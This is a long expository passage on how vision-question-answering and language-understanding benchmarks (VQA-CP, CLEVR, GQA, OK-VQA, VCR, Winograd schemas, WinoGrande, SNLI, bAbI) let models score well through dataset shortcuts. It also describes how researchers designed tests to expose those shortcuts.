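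Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, who had all worked on the Teney study, tested this explanation in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). They used the methods to train the same model with the relevance scores reversed, so that it learned to attend to the regions people had found least useful, and again with random scores.

| Regions the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
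|---|---|---|
| None in particular (the plain model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Those people found relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Those people found least relevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed at the start | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing throughout training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between good and bad advice were too small to be statistically significant. All the versions did worse than the plain model on their own training questions, scoring 70% to 76% compared with its 84%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training had made the model forget some of its priors, which helps on VQA-CP whatever the advice was.

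They then got the same benefit without any advice by adding a penalty that pushes the model towards scoring every possible answer zero, right or wrong. With the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9%.

Human advice had some effect on which image regions the models relied on, but most of their correct answers were still not properly grounded. Shrestha and colleagues counted an answer as properly grounded if the region that most influenced it was among the three most relevant ones. By this standard, 29.76% of the correct answers from HINT and 19.78% of those from SCR were properly grounded, which was higher than with random or reversed advice.

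*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) partly defended these methods. It pointed out that such models work from a list of objects reported by a detector, not from the photograph itself, and that the detector makes mistakes. In experiments on GQA, a dataset whose questions a program generated from detailed descriptions of photographs, only 30% of the training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them. More than half of the objects marked as relevant were irrelevant ones that were just nearby. Training a model to look at the relevant objects can't help when the detector has not reported them.

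Reich and Schultz supplied the missing objects during training, and tested only on questions for which the detector had found every relevant object. In a test with changed priors, the most successful method, VisFIS, then added 6.3 points, compared with 0.9 under the usual conditions. HINT and SCR went from slightly harmful to slightly helpful, adding less than two points each. So training a model to look in the right place can work when the relevant objects are in its input. The earlier gains on VQA-CP still can't be due to looking in the right place, because random advice produced them too.

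In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), the same two researchers checked whether right answers on VQA-CP v2 depended on the relevant objects. UpDn, a widely used model that weighs detected objects according to the question, answered 14% of the test questions correctly with good grounding and 36% correctly with bad grounding. Changing the priors had made guessing harder, but a model could still answer correctly without relying on the relevant objects.

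### Shortcuts that use the image

VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer, but a model can also take a shortcut through the picture, as the tennis court example shows. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the VQA v2 training data systematically for such shortcuts. They reduced each example to the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. A program then looked for combinations of words and objects that occur often and usually have the same answer.

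It found about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combine words in the question with objects in the image. Under one rule, the answer is "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. This was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applied to and 99% of the 291 in the validation data. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the field behind the player is for soccer. A program that only applies the rules scored 42.26% on the validation questions, close to the blind model's 44.12%, although the two mostly used different shortcuts.

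Dancette and colleagues then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. On these counterexamples, UpDn scored 33.91%, compared with 63.52% on the whole validation set. Other models also dropped by about 29 points. Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole drop, because questions with unusual answers tend to be harder in other ways too. But models with similar overall scores could still differ on the counterexamples. BLOCK was 0.37 points ahead of UpDn on the whole set but 1.00 behind on the counterexamples, so its small lead came from the other, easier questions.

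They also tried the methods that had done well on VQA-CP. RUBi and LMH train a blind model alongside the main one and give less weight to questions the blind model answers well. CSS adds altered copies of training examples. The last row is the random-image penalty from Teney and colleagues.

| Method, applied to UpDn | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2, all questions | VQA v2, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
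| None | 39.74 | 63.52 | 33.91 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 61.88 | 32.25 |
| LMH | 52.05 | 61.15 | 34.26 |
| LMH with CSS | 58.95 | 53.55 | 34.36 |
| Random images | 55.37 | 63.34 | 34.41 |

LMH with CSS gained about 19 points of accuracy on VQA-CP, but it lost ten on ordinary questions and gained less than half a point on the counterexamples. None of the methods did much better on the counterexamples, and RUBi did slightly worse than the baseline. Cadène, who co-reported these results, was also first author on the RUBi paper.

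In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced VQA-VS, a dataset with separate tests for nine kinds of shortcut. Some involve only the question, such as its opening words or a keyword like "banana". Others involve an object in the image, or an object and a word together. They kept the natural biases in the training data and filled each test with examples whose answers are rare for that shortcut. Because the training data was not arranged to oppose the tests, a model can't exploit them by simply reversing the patterns it learned in training. VQA-VS also has an ordinary test set, so researchers can compare the same trained model under both conditions.

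UpDn averaged 46.80% over the nine tests. Adding LMH lowered this average to 45.85% and the ordinary score from 65.20% to 56.89%. LMH helped slightly on the test based on opening words, the shortcut it was designed to counter, but hurt on most of the others. Another method, SSL, had raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP from 41.57% to 57.59%. On VQA-VS it helped only when Si and colleagues chose its settings with out-of-distribution questions, and then by about a quarter of a point. When they chose the settings with ordinary validation questions, SSL lowered the score by 1.18 points.

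LXMERT, which has no special protection against shortcuts, was the best model on all nine tests, with an average of 53.70%. It also had the best ordinary score, 72.21%. Its developers had trained it on a large collection of images with text before training it on the questions. On VQA-CP it had scored lower than UpDn with LMH or SSL, so a researcher who relied on that test would have picked a weaker model. Better general training seems to have helped more than correcting for particular biases, but it has not removed the problem. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) found that language priors could still override what the image showed in five recent models from three families.

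### What the critics recommended

Teney and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using VQA-CP. They recommended testing the same trained model on both the changed test set and held-out training questions, without retraining it in between. They also advised focusing on questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical, where random guessing helps little. Small gains should be reported as averages over several training runs, because the same method's score can vary between runs.

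Shrestha and colleagues added that researchers should also report the score on the training questions. A model that really uses the image should not have to get worse at the training questions to do better on the test. They also wanted datasets that record the relevant objects for every question, and tasks that require a system to point to what it is talking about.

Si and colleagues were stricter about tuning. They objected to using an out-of-distribution validation set in place of the test set, because it still gives researchers information about how the test will differ from the training data, which they would not have in practice. Their own benchmark therefore allows only an ordinary validation set.

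Another test for grounding changes the picture itself, as Zhang and colleagues had done with clip art. Reich and Schultz did this in their second paper by editing the list of detected objects. If the answer to a GQA question was "cat", they replaced the cat with a dog or a bird and kept the question. UpDn scored 40.09% on the original versions and 16.27% on the altered ones. A rule-based system that looks up the objects named in the question scored 81.23% on the altered versions, so they were reasonable to ask of a model. After training with corrected object lists, UpDn reached 64.36%, although each answer appeared in training as often as before.

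Researchers were slow to move away from VQA-CP. Teney and colleagues showed in 2020 that random guessing could beat the published methods on some of its questions, but *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, published in September 2025, still described the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for studying bias.

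## Tests that measure the abilities one at a time

VQA-CP and the other rebuilt versions of the dataset made guessing harder, but each still gave a model a single average score on whatever questions people had happened to ask. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups tried to test the abilities separately. TDIUC sorts ordinary questions into categories. CLEVR and GQA use programs that generate questions from a detailed description of each image. OK-VQA and VCR use questions that people wrote to require outside knowledge or common sense.

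The table gives percentage scores from around the time each test came out. The TDIUC figures are averages over its categories, and a point on VCR requires both the right answer and the right justification.

| Test | Model without the image | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDIUC | 39.3 | 67.9 | – |
| CLEVR | 46.8 | 68.5 | 92.6 |
| GQA | 41.1 | 54.1 | 89.3 |
| OK-VQA | 14.9 | 27.8 | – |
| VCR | 35.0 | 44.0 | 85.0 |

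### TDIUC: the same kind of question, sorted

A year after their critical review of the field, Kafle and Kanan introduced the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC) in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017). It has about 1.65 million questions in 12 categories, including counting, color, activities, people's feelings and the positions of objects. Some questions come from VQA v1 and Visual Genome. A program generated others from existing labels of objects in photographs, and trained volunteers wrote the rest.

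One category consists of "absurd" questions, which ask about something that is not in the picture. The right answer is "does not apply".

Kafle and Kanan scored TDIUC as their review had proposed, by averaging the accuracies for the 12 categories, and this changed the order of the models. A plain four-layer network got 81.07% of all the questions right, while MCB, the 2016 contest winner, run without its attention mechanism, got 79.20%. Averaged over categories, MCB scored 65.75% and the plain network 60.87%, and MCB was ahead in nine of the 12.

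The plain network's overall lead of 1.9 points came from the absurd questions. These make up 22% of the dataset, and it beat MCB on them by 12.5 points, which added about 2.8 points to its lead. Better vision probably doesn't explain this, since a blind model scored 96.71% on the absurd questions. When the same questions appeared in TDIUC with pictures they did fit, the blind model scored 6.77%. It had learned which questions were usually absurd. So the category meant to force models to look at the image introduced a new shortcut, which Kafle and Kanan could see only because they scored the categories separately.

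They also computed accuracy separately for each answer and averaged the results within each category, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. On scene recognition, where five answers cover more than 80% of the questions, this lowered the accuracy of MCB with attention from 93.06% to 38.53%.

Separate scores can also help to find the cause of a failure. Kafle and Kanan tested MCB with attention, trained on VQA v1 and Visual Genome, on questions about whether various objects were present. It was right 86.3% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 11.2% when it was "no". After training on TDIUC, where the two answers are equally common, it scored 95.02% and 92.26%. The earlier training data, not the model's design, had caused the bias towards "yes".

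Giving every question type equal weight is no less arbitrary than weighting types by their number of questions. TDIUC has 657,134 questions about whether an object is present and 521 about what objects are useful for. If the test set has the same proportions, one question about usefulness affects the equally weighted average about 1,260 times as much as one about presence.

### CLEVR: questions with a known solution

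When a model gets a question about a photograph wrong, it may have failed to see something, misread the question or reasoned badly. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) studies reasoning by using images that are easy to recognize. The dataset has 100,000 computer-generated images, each containing three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colors. Common sense doesn't help a model guess an object's color, because none of these objects has a usual one.

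Since a program made the images, it has a full record of what is in each one. Every question also exists as a second, short program, which computes the answer from that record. Johnson and colleagues work through the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with a small brown cube in front, a gray cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back:

1. *scene* returns all three objects.
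2. *filter_shape(cylinder)* keeps the cylinder.
3. *unique* checks that only one object is left, so that "the cylinder" makes sense.
4. *relate(behind)* returns everything behind the cylinder, which is the large cube.
5. *filter_shape(cube)* keeps the cubes in that set, so the large cube stays.
6. *unique* checks again that there is only one.
7. *query_color* returns "brown".

The steps show which abilities a question requires, so researchers can compare, for example, counting questions with comparison questions. The generator also rejects questions that have no clear answer or mention an object unnecessarily, and it balances the answers within each family of similar questions.

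Knowing the steps also let researchers look for shortcuts systematically. In this example both cubes are brown, so a model that ignores "behind the cylinder" and answers "What color is the cube?" is still right. Johnson and colleagues removed steps from each program until they had the shortest one that gave the same answer. Models' accuracy on questions about an object's attributes was unrelated to the length of the full program but fell as the shortest sufficient program got longer, so many long questions were easier than their length suggested.

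The best model at release, the stacked attention model, did well on naming an object's attributes. On comparing two objects, every model scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the stacked attention model's attention could not handle two objects at once. They also trained it on images in which cubes had four of the colors and cylinders the other four, then tested it with the colors swapped. Its accuracy on the colors of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, so it had learned which colors went with which shapes, even though it had seen spheres in all eight colors.

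### How soon general networks solved it

CLEVR appeared in December 2016. By June 2017, Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, had reached 95.5%, above the human score of 92.6%. Their relation network divides the image into a grid and runs the same small network on every pair of cells, together with the question. It then adds up the results and passes the sum to another network for the answer:

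answer = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

Here oᵢ and oⱼ are two cells and q is the question. The design builds in comparison, which the earlier models seemed to lack.

The next month, *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (Perez, de Vries and colleagues, 2017) reached 97.6% accuracy with a network that had no special parts for reasoning. In September, *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) presented a more general version that scored 97.7%. An ordinary image network computes a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each respond to some visual pattern. FiLM replaces each map F with γF + β, where another network computes the numbers γ and β from the question. The question can therefore strengthen some features and switch others off. An earlier method scored 96.9% after learning from 700,000 of the stored programs, while FiLM learned only from images, questions and answers.

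The first diagnosis was partly wrong. When Santoro and colleagues retuned the stacked attention model and trained all of its parts together, its overall score rose from 68.5% to 76.6%, and its score on comparing attributes rose from 52.3% to 75.4%. So attention could compare two objects fairly well after better training. Even a test that isolates one ability may not show whether a model fails because of its design or its training.

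It is less clear how much the high scores reflect reasoning. They do show that ordinary networks can learn to follow several steps when the data give little reward for guessing, which many researchers had doubted. But CLEVR is narrow, with 96 possible kinds of object and 28 possible answers, and it supplies about 700,000 training questions. Johnson and colleagues had warned that a hand-written system could do well on it and be useless elsewhere. *CLOSURE* (2019), a later test that combines CLEVR's phrases in new ways, cautions that scores of 97–99% may give the impression that a model can answer any question made from the same phrases. A score above the human one also doesn't mean much here, since people lost most of their points through carelessness in counting and comparing numbers.

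### GQA: the same method on photographs

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied the idea of stored programs to real photographs. It started from Visual Genome's scene graphs, which people had written to list the objects in each picture, with their attributes and their relations to each other. A program turned these into about 22 million questions, such as "What color is the apple on the white table?" Hudson and Manning kept 1.7 million after evening out the answers, but left common answers somewhat more common than rare ones to keep some of the tendencies of the real world.

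Because the programs make the meaning of each question explicit, Hudson and Manning could also test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, if there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple and there is a red fruit to the left of the plate. Their consistency score measures a model's accuracy on questions whose answers follow from those it got right. People scored 98.4%. The best model, MAC, which had been designed for CLEVR, scored 81.59%, so it got nearly one in five of the answers it should have been able to infer wrong.

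Consistency is worth measuring, but a model can score well above zero without seeing the image. The blind model scored 68.68%, and many of the questions that follow from an answer are yes/no questions, which it answered correctly 61.90% of the time. MAC's score of 81.59% is therefore only about 13 points better than blind guessing.

Balancing did not remove the shortcuts either. On questions about whether an object is present, the blind model scored 74.33% and MAC 81.49%. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which scores common and rare answers separately within each group of similar questions. In a group about the color of roses, for example, "red" is common and "blue" is rare. Models did badly on the rare answers, and none of the bias-reduction methods tested in the study improved their performance on them.

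### OK-VQA: knowledge from outside the picture

Marino and colleagues had concluded that most VQA questions need little background knowledge, so they set out to collect questions that do need it. For example, one picture shows a teddy bear, and the question is which American president is associated with it. They had online workers write 86,700 questions, then filtered them by hand and kept 34,921 that required knowledge. They also kept at most five questions with the same most common answer because, for instance, nearly every question about the season came with a picture of snow and the answer "winter". This left 14,055 questions.

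The best models from the VQA contests scored 25% to 26%, compared with 72.41% for the 2018 contest winner on the usual questions. Adding a component that looked up Wikipedia articles raised the best score by 1.4 points, to 27.84%. A model that could not see the images scored 14.93%, which suggests that the filtering worked and that the images mattered.

It is harder to tell whether the low scores reflect a lack of knowledge. This dataset had 9,009 training questions, while VQA v1 had hundreds of thousands, and it was designed so that few answers appeared often. The models would probably have scored much lower than on VQA even if the questions had required no knowledge.

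*Select, Substitute, Search* (2021) found that only 18% of OK-VQA questions require a model to recognize an object and then reason with an outside source. Another 7% only require reading text in the picture, and 12% ask for opinion or speculation. *A-OKVQA* (2022), which introduced a successor dataset, adds that the questions mostly require knowledge that is simple to look up, and that most take little reasoning. Almost half of the test answers also appear in the training set, and systems improved their scores by choosing only from the most frequent training answers, much as they had on VQA v1.

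### VCR: an answer and a reason

Few of the questions in VQA v1 are "why" questions. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), in which 38% of the questions are "why" or "how" questions. Workers looked at 110,000 stills from films and wrote questions, answers and reasons in full sentences. A question might be why one person is pointing a gun at another. The model first picks one of four answers, for example that they are robbing a bank. If it is right, it then picks one of four reasons for that answer, for example that there is a vault in the background. Random guessing gets both right one time in 16.

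Multiple choice avoids exact matching, but the wrong options in earlier datasets had often been easy to spot. In VCR they are correct answers to other questions, and every answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one. A model that sees only the options therefore learns nothing from how often it has met them. A program chooses the wrong options by giving each candidate answer rⱼ for question qᵢ the weight

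log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ))

The first term is high if the candidate seems relevant to the question. The second is low if the candidate means nearly the same as the right answer rᵢ, and so might also be right. The number λ balances the two terms, and the team chose a value at which people still scored above 90%.

This worked when a model saw only the options. BERT, a language model, then scored 27.7% on the answers, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Given the question as well, but still no image, it scored 53.9% on the answers and 35.0% on answer and reason together. On that combined measure, the best existing VQA model scored 17.2%, even though it saw the image, and R2C, which was built for the task on top of BERT, scored 44.0%.

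R2C depended more on its word representations than on its visual features. Its score on the validation questions fell from 43.1% to 33.8% without visual features, and to 18.3% when older word representations were instead substituted for BERT's. VCR was presumably testing commonsense about people, but in 2018 much of a model's score depended on how well it handled language.

The Visual Commonsense Reasoning test asks models for a reason as well as an answer, which was supposed to show that they were right for the right reasons. But the team trained separate models for the answers and the reasons, and the scores look as if the two were independent. R2C chose the right answer 65.1% of the time and the right reason 67.3% of the time. It got both right 44.0% of the time, close to the 43.8% expected by chance if the two were unrelated. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*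 (2022) helps explain this by showing that models chose reasons largely by the words they shared with the right answer. For example, if the answer says that two people are robbing a bank, the reason will probably mention a bank too. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) found a similar reliance on words shared by the question and answer, and proposes a version of the test without such overlaps.

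### What control costs

The original argument for VQA relied on people asking whatever they liked, but questions in CLEVR and GQA are limited to what the designers put into the templates. The designers therefore decide in advance which abilities matter. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), a survey, notes that CLEVR's images lack the lighting, variety and ambiguity of real ones, and that its questions are not ones that users of a VQA system would want to ask.

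GQA is closer to ordinary use. Hudson and Manning argue that its questions are a good stand-in for human ones, though they admit the questions are not natural. Their evidence is that a MAC model trained only on GQA scored 52.1% on VQA, compared with 68.3% for the same design trained on VQA itself. Their conclusion seems generous, since blind models had scored over 40% on both versions of VQA. The two tests seem to reward rather different things, because a MAC model trained on VQA scored 39.8% on GQA, slightly less than GQA's own blind model.

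Some of the difference results directly from the control. GQA's generator avoids asking what is on a table, because several things may be on it, making the answer ambiguous. People often ask such questions, and understanding them includes working out which thing they mean.

OK-VQA and VCR kept questions written by people, so it is much less certain what each question tests than in CLEVR, where anyone can read off the steps a question requires. A second group of researchers found that less than a fifth of OK-VQA's questions needed outside knowledge, which the dataset seemed to test.

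### Separate tests or one broad task

Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan made the general case for separate tests in 2019. They argued that separate scores would keep averages from hiding weak skills and let researchers compare a model's score on each skill with what it could get by shallow guessing. They also suggested tests that are hard to guess. A model might have to mark every red car in a photograph that also contains cars of other colors and red things that are not cars. More distractors make a lucky guess less likely, so a right answer should count for more.

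They also proposed a "decathlon" in which a single model would answer questions, point to objects and handle unanswerable requests. In their account, researchers had split into two camps, one building models for photographs and the other for generated scenes like CLEVR's, and seldom tried their models on the other camp's data. Shrestha had found that most models designed for one kind of image did poorly on the other. A decathlon would also address the main weakness of a test like CLEVR, which is that someone can build a network that can do only that test.

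Kafle and colleagues call controlled tests a "necessary adjunct" to open-ended benchmarks, and Johnson and colleagues likewise meant CLEVR to be used alongside other datasets. Kafle and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to divide the task into skills.

One good reason to keep a broad task is that abilities have to work together. A system could pass separate tests of counting, color and position and still fail to count the red cups on the left-hand table. CLEVR tests such combinations, but only among the few skills it covers.

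People's questions also bring up abilities that nobody thought to list. Neither the 2015 list of abilities nor TDIUC's 12 categories includes reading the text in a picture, but 7% of the questions in OK-VQA require it, even though that dataset was meant to test something else. Anyone who photographs a medicine bottle to ask what it is also needs a system that can read the label.

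## The same argument made for language tests

Language researchers also wanted tests that could be scored automatically but passed only by understanding the text. Researchers proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011, then a very large dataset for natural language inference and a set of small tasks called bAbI in 2015. All three had problems much like VQA's.

### One changed word

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) objected that the Turing test makes a machine pretend to be a person and that a program can get by on evasive replies. Malinowski and Fritz later made the second objection too. Levesque and his coauthors wanted a test that adults find easy, that needs no expert judge, and that people pass by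 doing something we would call thinking.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. Both sentences contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and the changed word decides which. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

With "big", the pronoun means the trophy, and with "small", it means the suitcase. Readers know that an object doesn't fit in a space smaller than itself, so they choose correctly without noticing the ambiguity. Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis used a similar pair of sentences, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it.

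A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, or the noun more common in print, ignores the changed word. It therefore gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair and gets one of them wrong. The Winograd Schema Challenge uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program should score about 50%. VQA v2 later used the same idea for images.

That leaves the changed word as the only useful clue, and Levesque and colleagues tried to ensure that it would not give away the answer by itself. They ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant, and a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. But trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. They called sentence pairs like that one "Google-proof", because searching a large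 collection of text would probably not help.

However, the argument only rules out counting which words occur near each other, which is roughly what a web search could do in 2011. A language model estimates how probable a whole sentence is, so it can take "doesn't fit", "in" and "too big" into account together. It is debatable whether this amounts to knowing something about sizes, but the estimate is still a statistic about words, and the test's design does not exclude it.

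### The 2016 contest

*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2017) describes the only contest held. Nuance, a speech software company, offered $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90% in two rounds. Good schemas are hard to write (Davis managed about three an hour), so the organizers saved them for the second round. The first round used passages with ambiguous pronouns, mostly from books, such as one in which a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did".

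*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that 21 people gave the intended answer to 91% of the candidate questions. The organizers then chose, for the first round, 60 questions on which people agreed reliably.

Four teams entered six systems, which scored between 32% and 58%. Quan Liu's team at the University of Science and Technology of China had the best score, after the organizers corrected input punctuation that affected a handful of questions. Nobody qualified for the second round, so the contest never tested a system on an actual Winograd schema.

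According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), most of the other entrants had given their systems only the specific knowledge needed for the published examples. These systems did no better than chance on new examples.

### Language models catch up

In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le tried a much simpler method. They replaced the pronoun with each of the two candidates and chose the sentence to which a language model gave the higher probability. The table gives the scores that Kocijan and colleagues report for the standard set of 273 sentences. The last column shows whether the developers had also trained the model on similar pronoun problems.

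| Year | Model | Score (%) | Trained on similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7 | No |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7 | No |
| 2019 | BERT | 72.5 | Yes |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | 90.1 | Yes |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3 | No |

People scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another, so the best models had nearly caught up within two years.

Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that word associations alone were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Here "it" is probably the roof, because people repair roofs more often than trees. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these associations explain little of the 90%.

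Elazar and colleagues suggested in 2021 that lax scoring, remaining patterns in the data and knowledge leaked from the huge training texts had also inflated the results. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the study covered only models trained on such problems, so it leaves out results like GPT-3's.

### WinoGrande and adversarial filtering

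One response was to build a larger and harder test. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, used adversarial filtering, in which a program removes the questions that simple models find easy. They proceeded as follows:

1. Online workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, to keep the topics varied.
2. Three other workers checked each sentence, and about 53,000 of the 77,000 sentences passed.
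3. The team trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 6,000 of these and then discarded them. It used this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
4. A program called AfLite trained 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a random 10,000 problems, and had them predict the answers to the rest.
5. It removed up to 500 of the problems that the classifiers most often got right, as long as at least 75% of the predictions for each were correct. It repeated steps 4 and 5 until a round removed fewer than 500.

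This left 12,282 problems. The filter caught patterns that were hard to see in single words. For example, a sentence might say that William can climb only beginner walls, that Jason climbs advanced ones, and that "he" was very weak. The negative word goes with the person already described less favorably, so a model can tell who "he" is without knowing anything about climbing.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the new test, and people scored 94.0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained models that were given only the words right around the blank that replaced the pronoun, much like a blind model in VQA. These models scored 50% to 52%, so by that measure the filtering had worked.

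But AfLite often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that about a third of the remaining questions had no partner, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The partner makes a cue useless, because a cue that points to the right answer in one sentence points to the wrong answer in the other. So although AfLite protected against the patterns it could detect, breaking up pairs weakened the protection against others.

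Kocijan and colleagues also found carelessly written questions that the filter had kept. In one, a doctor diagnoses Robert with anxiety and Justin with bipolar disorder, and the reader has to say who had terrible nerves.

By 2021 UNICORN, a model trained on several commonsense datasets, scored about 91% on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025), which tests models on reworded versions of the WinoGrande problems, lists a score of 87.5% on the originals for GPT-4 given a few examples. WinoGrande therefore stayed difficult for about two years, even though its developers had designed it to be hard for the models of the day.

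### What the defeat showed

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to design the challenge, co-wrote a retrospective on its defeat in 2022. They and their co-authors say they had wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to score and an adequate measure of commonsense reasoning. They judge that it met the first two aims and failed the third.

Their main explanation is that they had assumed a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people seem to need it. The list of abilities in the 2015 VQA paper relied on the same assumption. They add that the schemas covered only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing on ethics, crafts or what one person believes about another's beliefs.

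They had also considered requiring programs to explain their answers, but decided against it because there was no clear way to grade the explanations. VQA's developers faced a similar problem with "Why" questions. Later datasets asked for reasons, and in 2022 models that chose the right noun still tended to choose the wrong explanation.

Kocijan and colleagues go further and say there was little evidence that language models could reason consistently with commonsense. This claim is now dated, because their evidence is mostly mistakes by models from around 2020, and later models make far fewer of them. Their narrower conclusion, that 90% on this test was weak evidence of general commonsense, does not depend on how good later models are.

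### Natural language inference with a sentence missing

In natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that Feng and colleagues used, a system decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The task's appeal is similar to VQA's, since a premise can be about anything and there are only three answers to score. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes the researcher Yoav Goldberg as suggesting that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

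The most popular dataset, SNLI, had about 550,000 pairs. Workers read a caption of a photograph and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each answer. For the sample caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the hypothesis that followed, a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the one that might be true, and a sentence about the pets sitting on a couch as the contradiction.

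In 2018 several groups trained models that were given only the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used an off-the-shelf program based on single words and pairs of neighboring words (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common answer.

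Poliak and colleagues used a neural network that saw only one sentence of each pair, and it got 69.0% on SNLI. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of the ten datasets they tested. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system that saw both sentences (80.6%).

The cues come from the ways workers saved effort. Denying a caption is a quick way to contradict it, so "nobody" and "no" are signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" is another, since a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. So is "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Hypotheses that follow from the premise tend to be short and vague, while those that might be true are longer and often give a reason. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose like catching a stick appear in the sample the workers had read.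 The questions that workers wrote for VQA v1 contain similar cues.

One of Poliak's ten datasets, whose pairs came from pronoun problems much like Winograd schemas, was an exception. The hypothesis-only model scored 49.95% on it, no better than guessing, and the best system with access to both sentences scored 49.5%. The paired design blocked the shortcut, but the models of the day could not solve the task any other way.

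Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test into "easy" problems, which their hypothesis-only program got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best full model they tried, scored 93.4% on the easy problems and 72.7% on the hard ones. They say that the bulk of such models' success comes from the easy problems. By my arithmetic from their figures, easy problems supplied about 72% of DIIN's correct answers, but they also made up 67% of the test. DIIN's score on the hard problems also suggests that it used the premise a good deal. The shortcut inflated the scores but did not fully account for them.

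Removing the easy problems would not have fully fixed the dataset either. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two answers, and a model could learn that instead. Methods that exploited VQA-CP relied on a similar reversal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across the three answers. Others try to correct the model during training, as RUBi and LMH did for VQA. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still starts from a hypothesis-only model for this purpose.

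### Twenty toy tasks

A few months before the VQA paper, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) released the bAbI tasks in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. Despite the title, they claimed only that a system that failed any of the 20 tasks would probably fail on real problems of the same kind. They thought a system that passed them all might still be far from full reasoning. The tasks are therefore a minimum requirement for understanding language, whereas step 5 of the argument for VQA treats a high score as proof of ability.

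A program wrote the stories by simulating a small world, like an old text adventure game, with about four people, six places and three objects. In one task, John is in the playground and has picked up the football, and the question is where the football is. Other tasks cover counting, negation, the order of events, relative sizes and finding a route. Each task tests one skill, with 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing, and the pass mark is 95%. CLEVR later took a similar approach with images.

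Weston and colleagues also released the stories in Hindi and with the English words scrambled. They wanted to test learning without letting knowledge of English help, so a good learning method should do about as well on all three versions.

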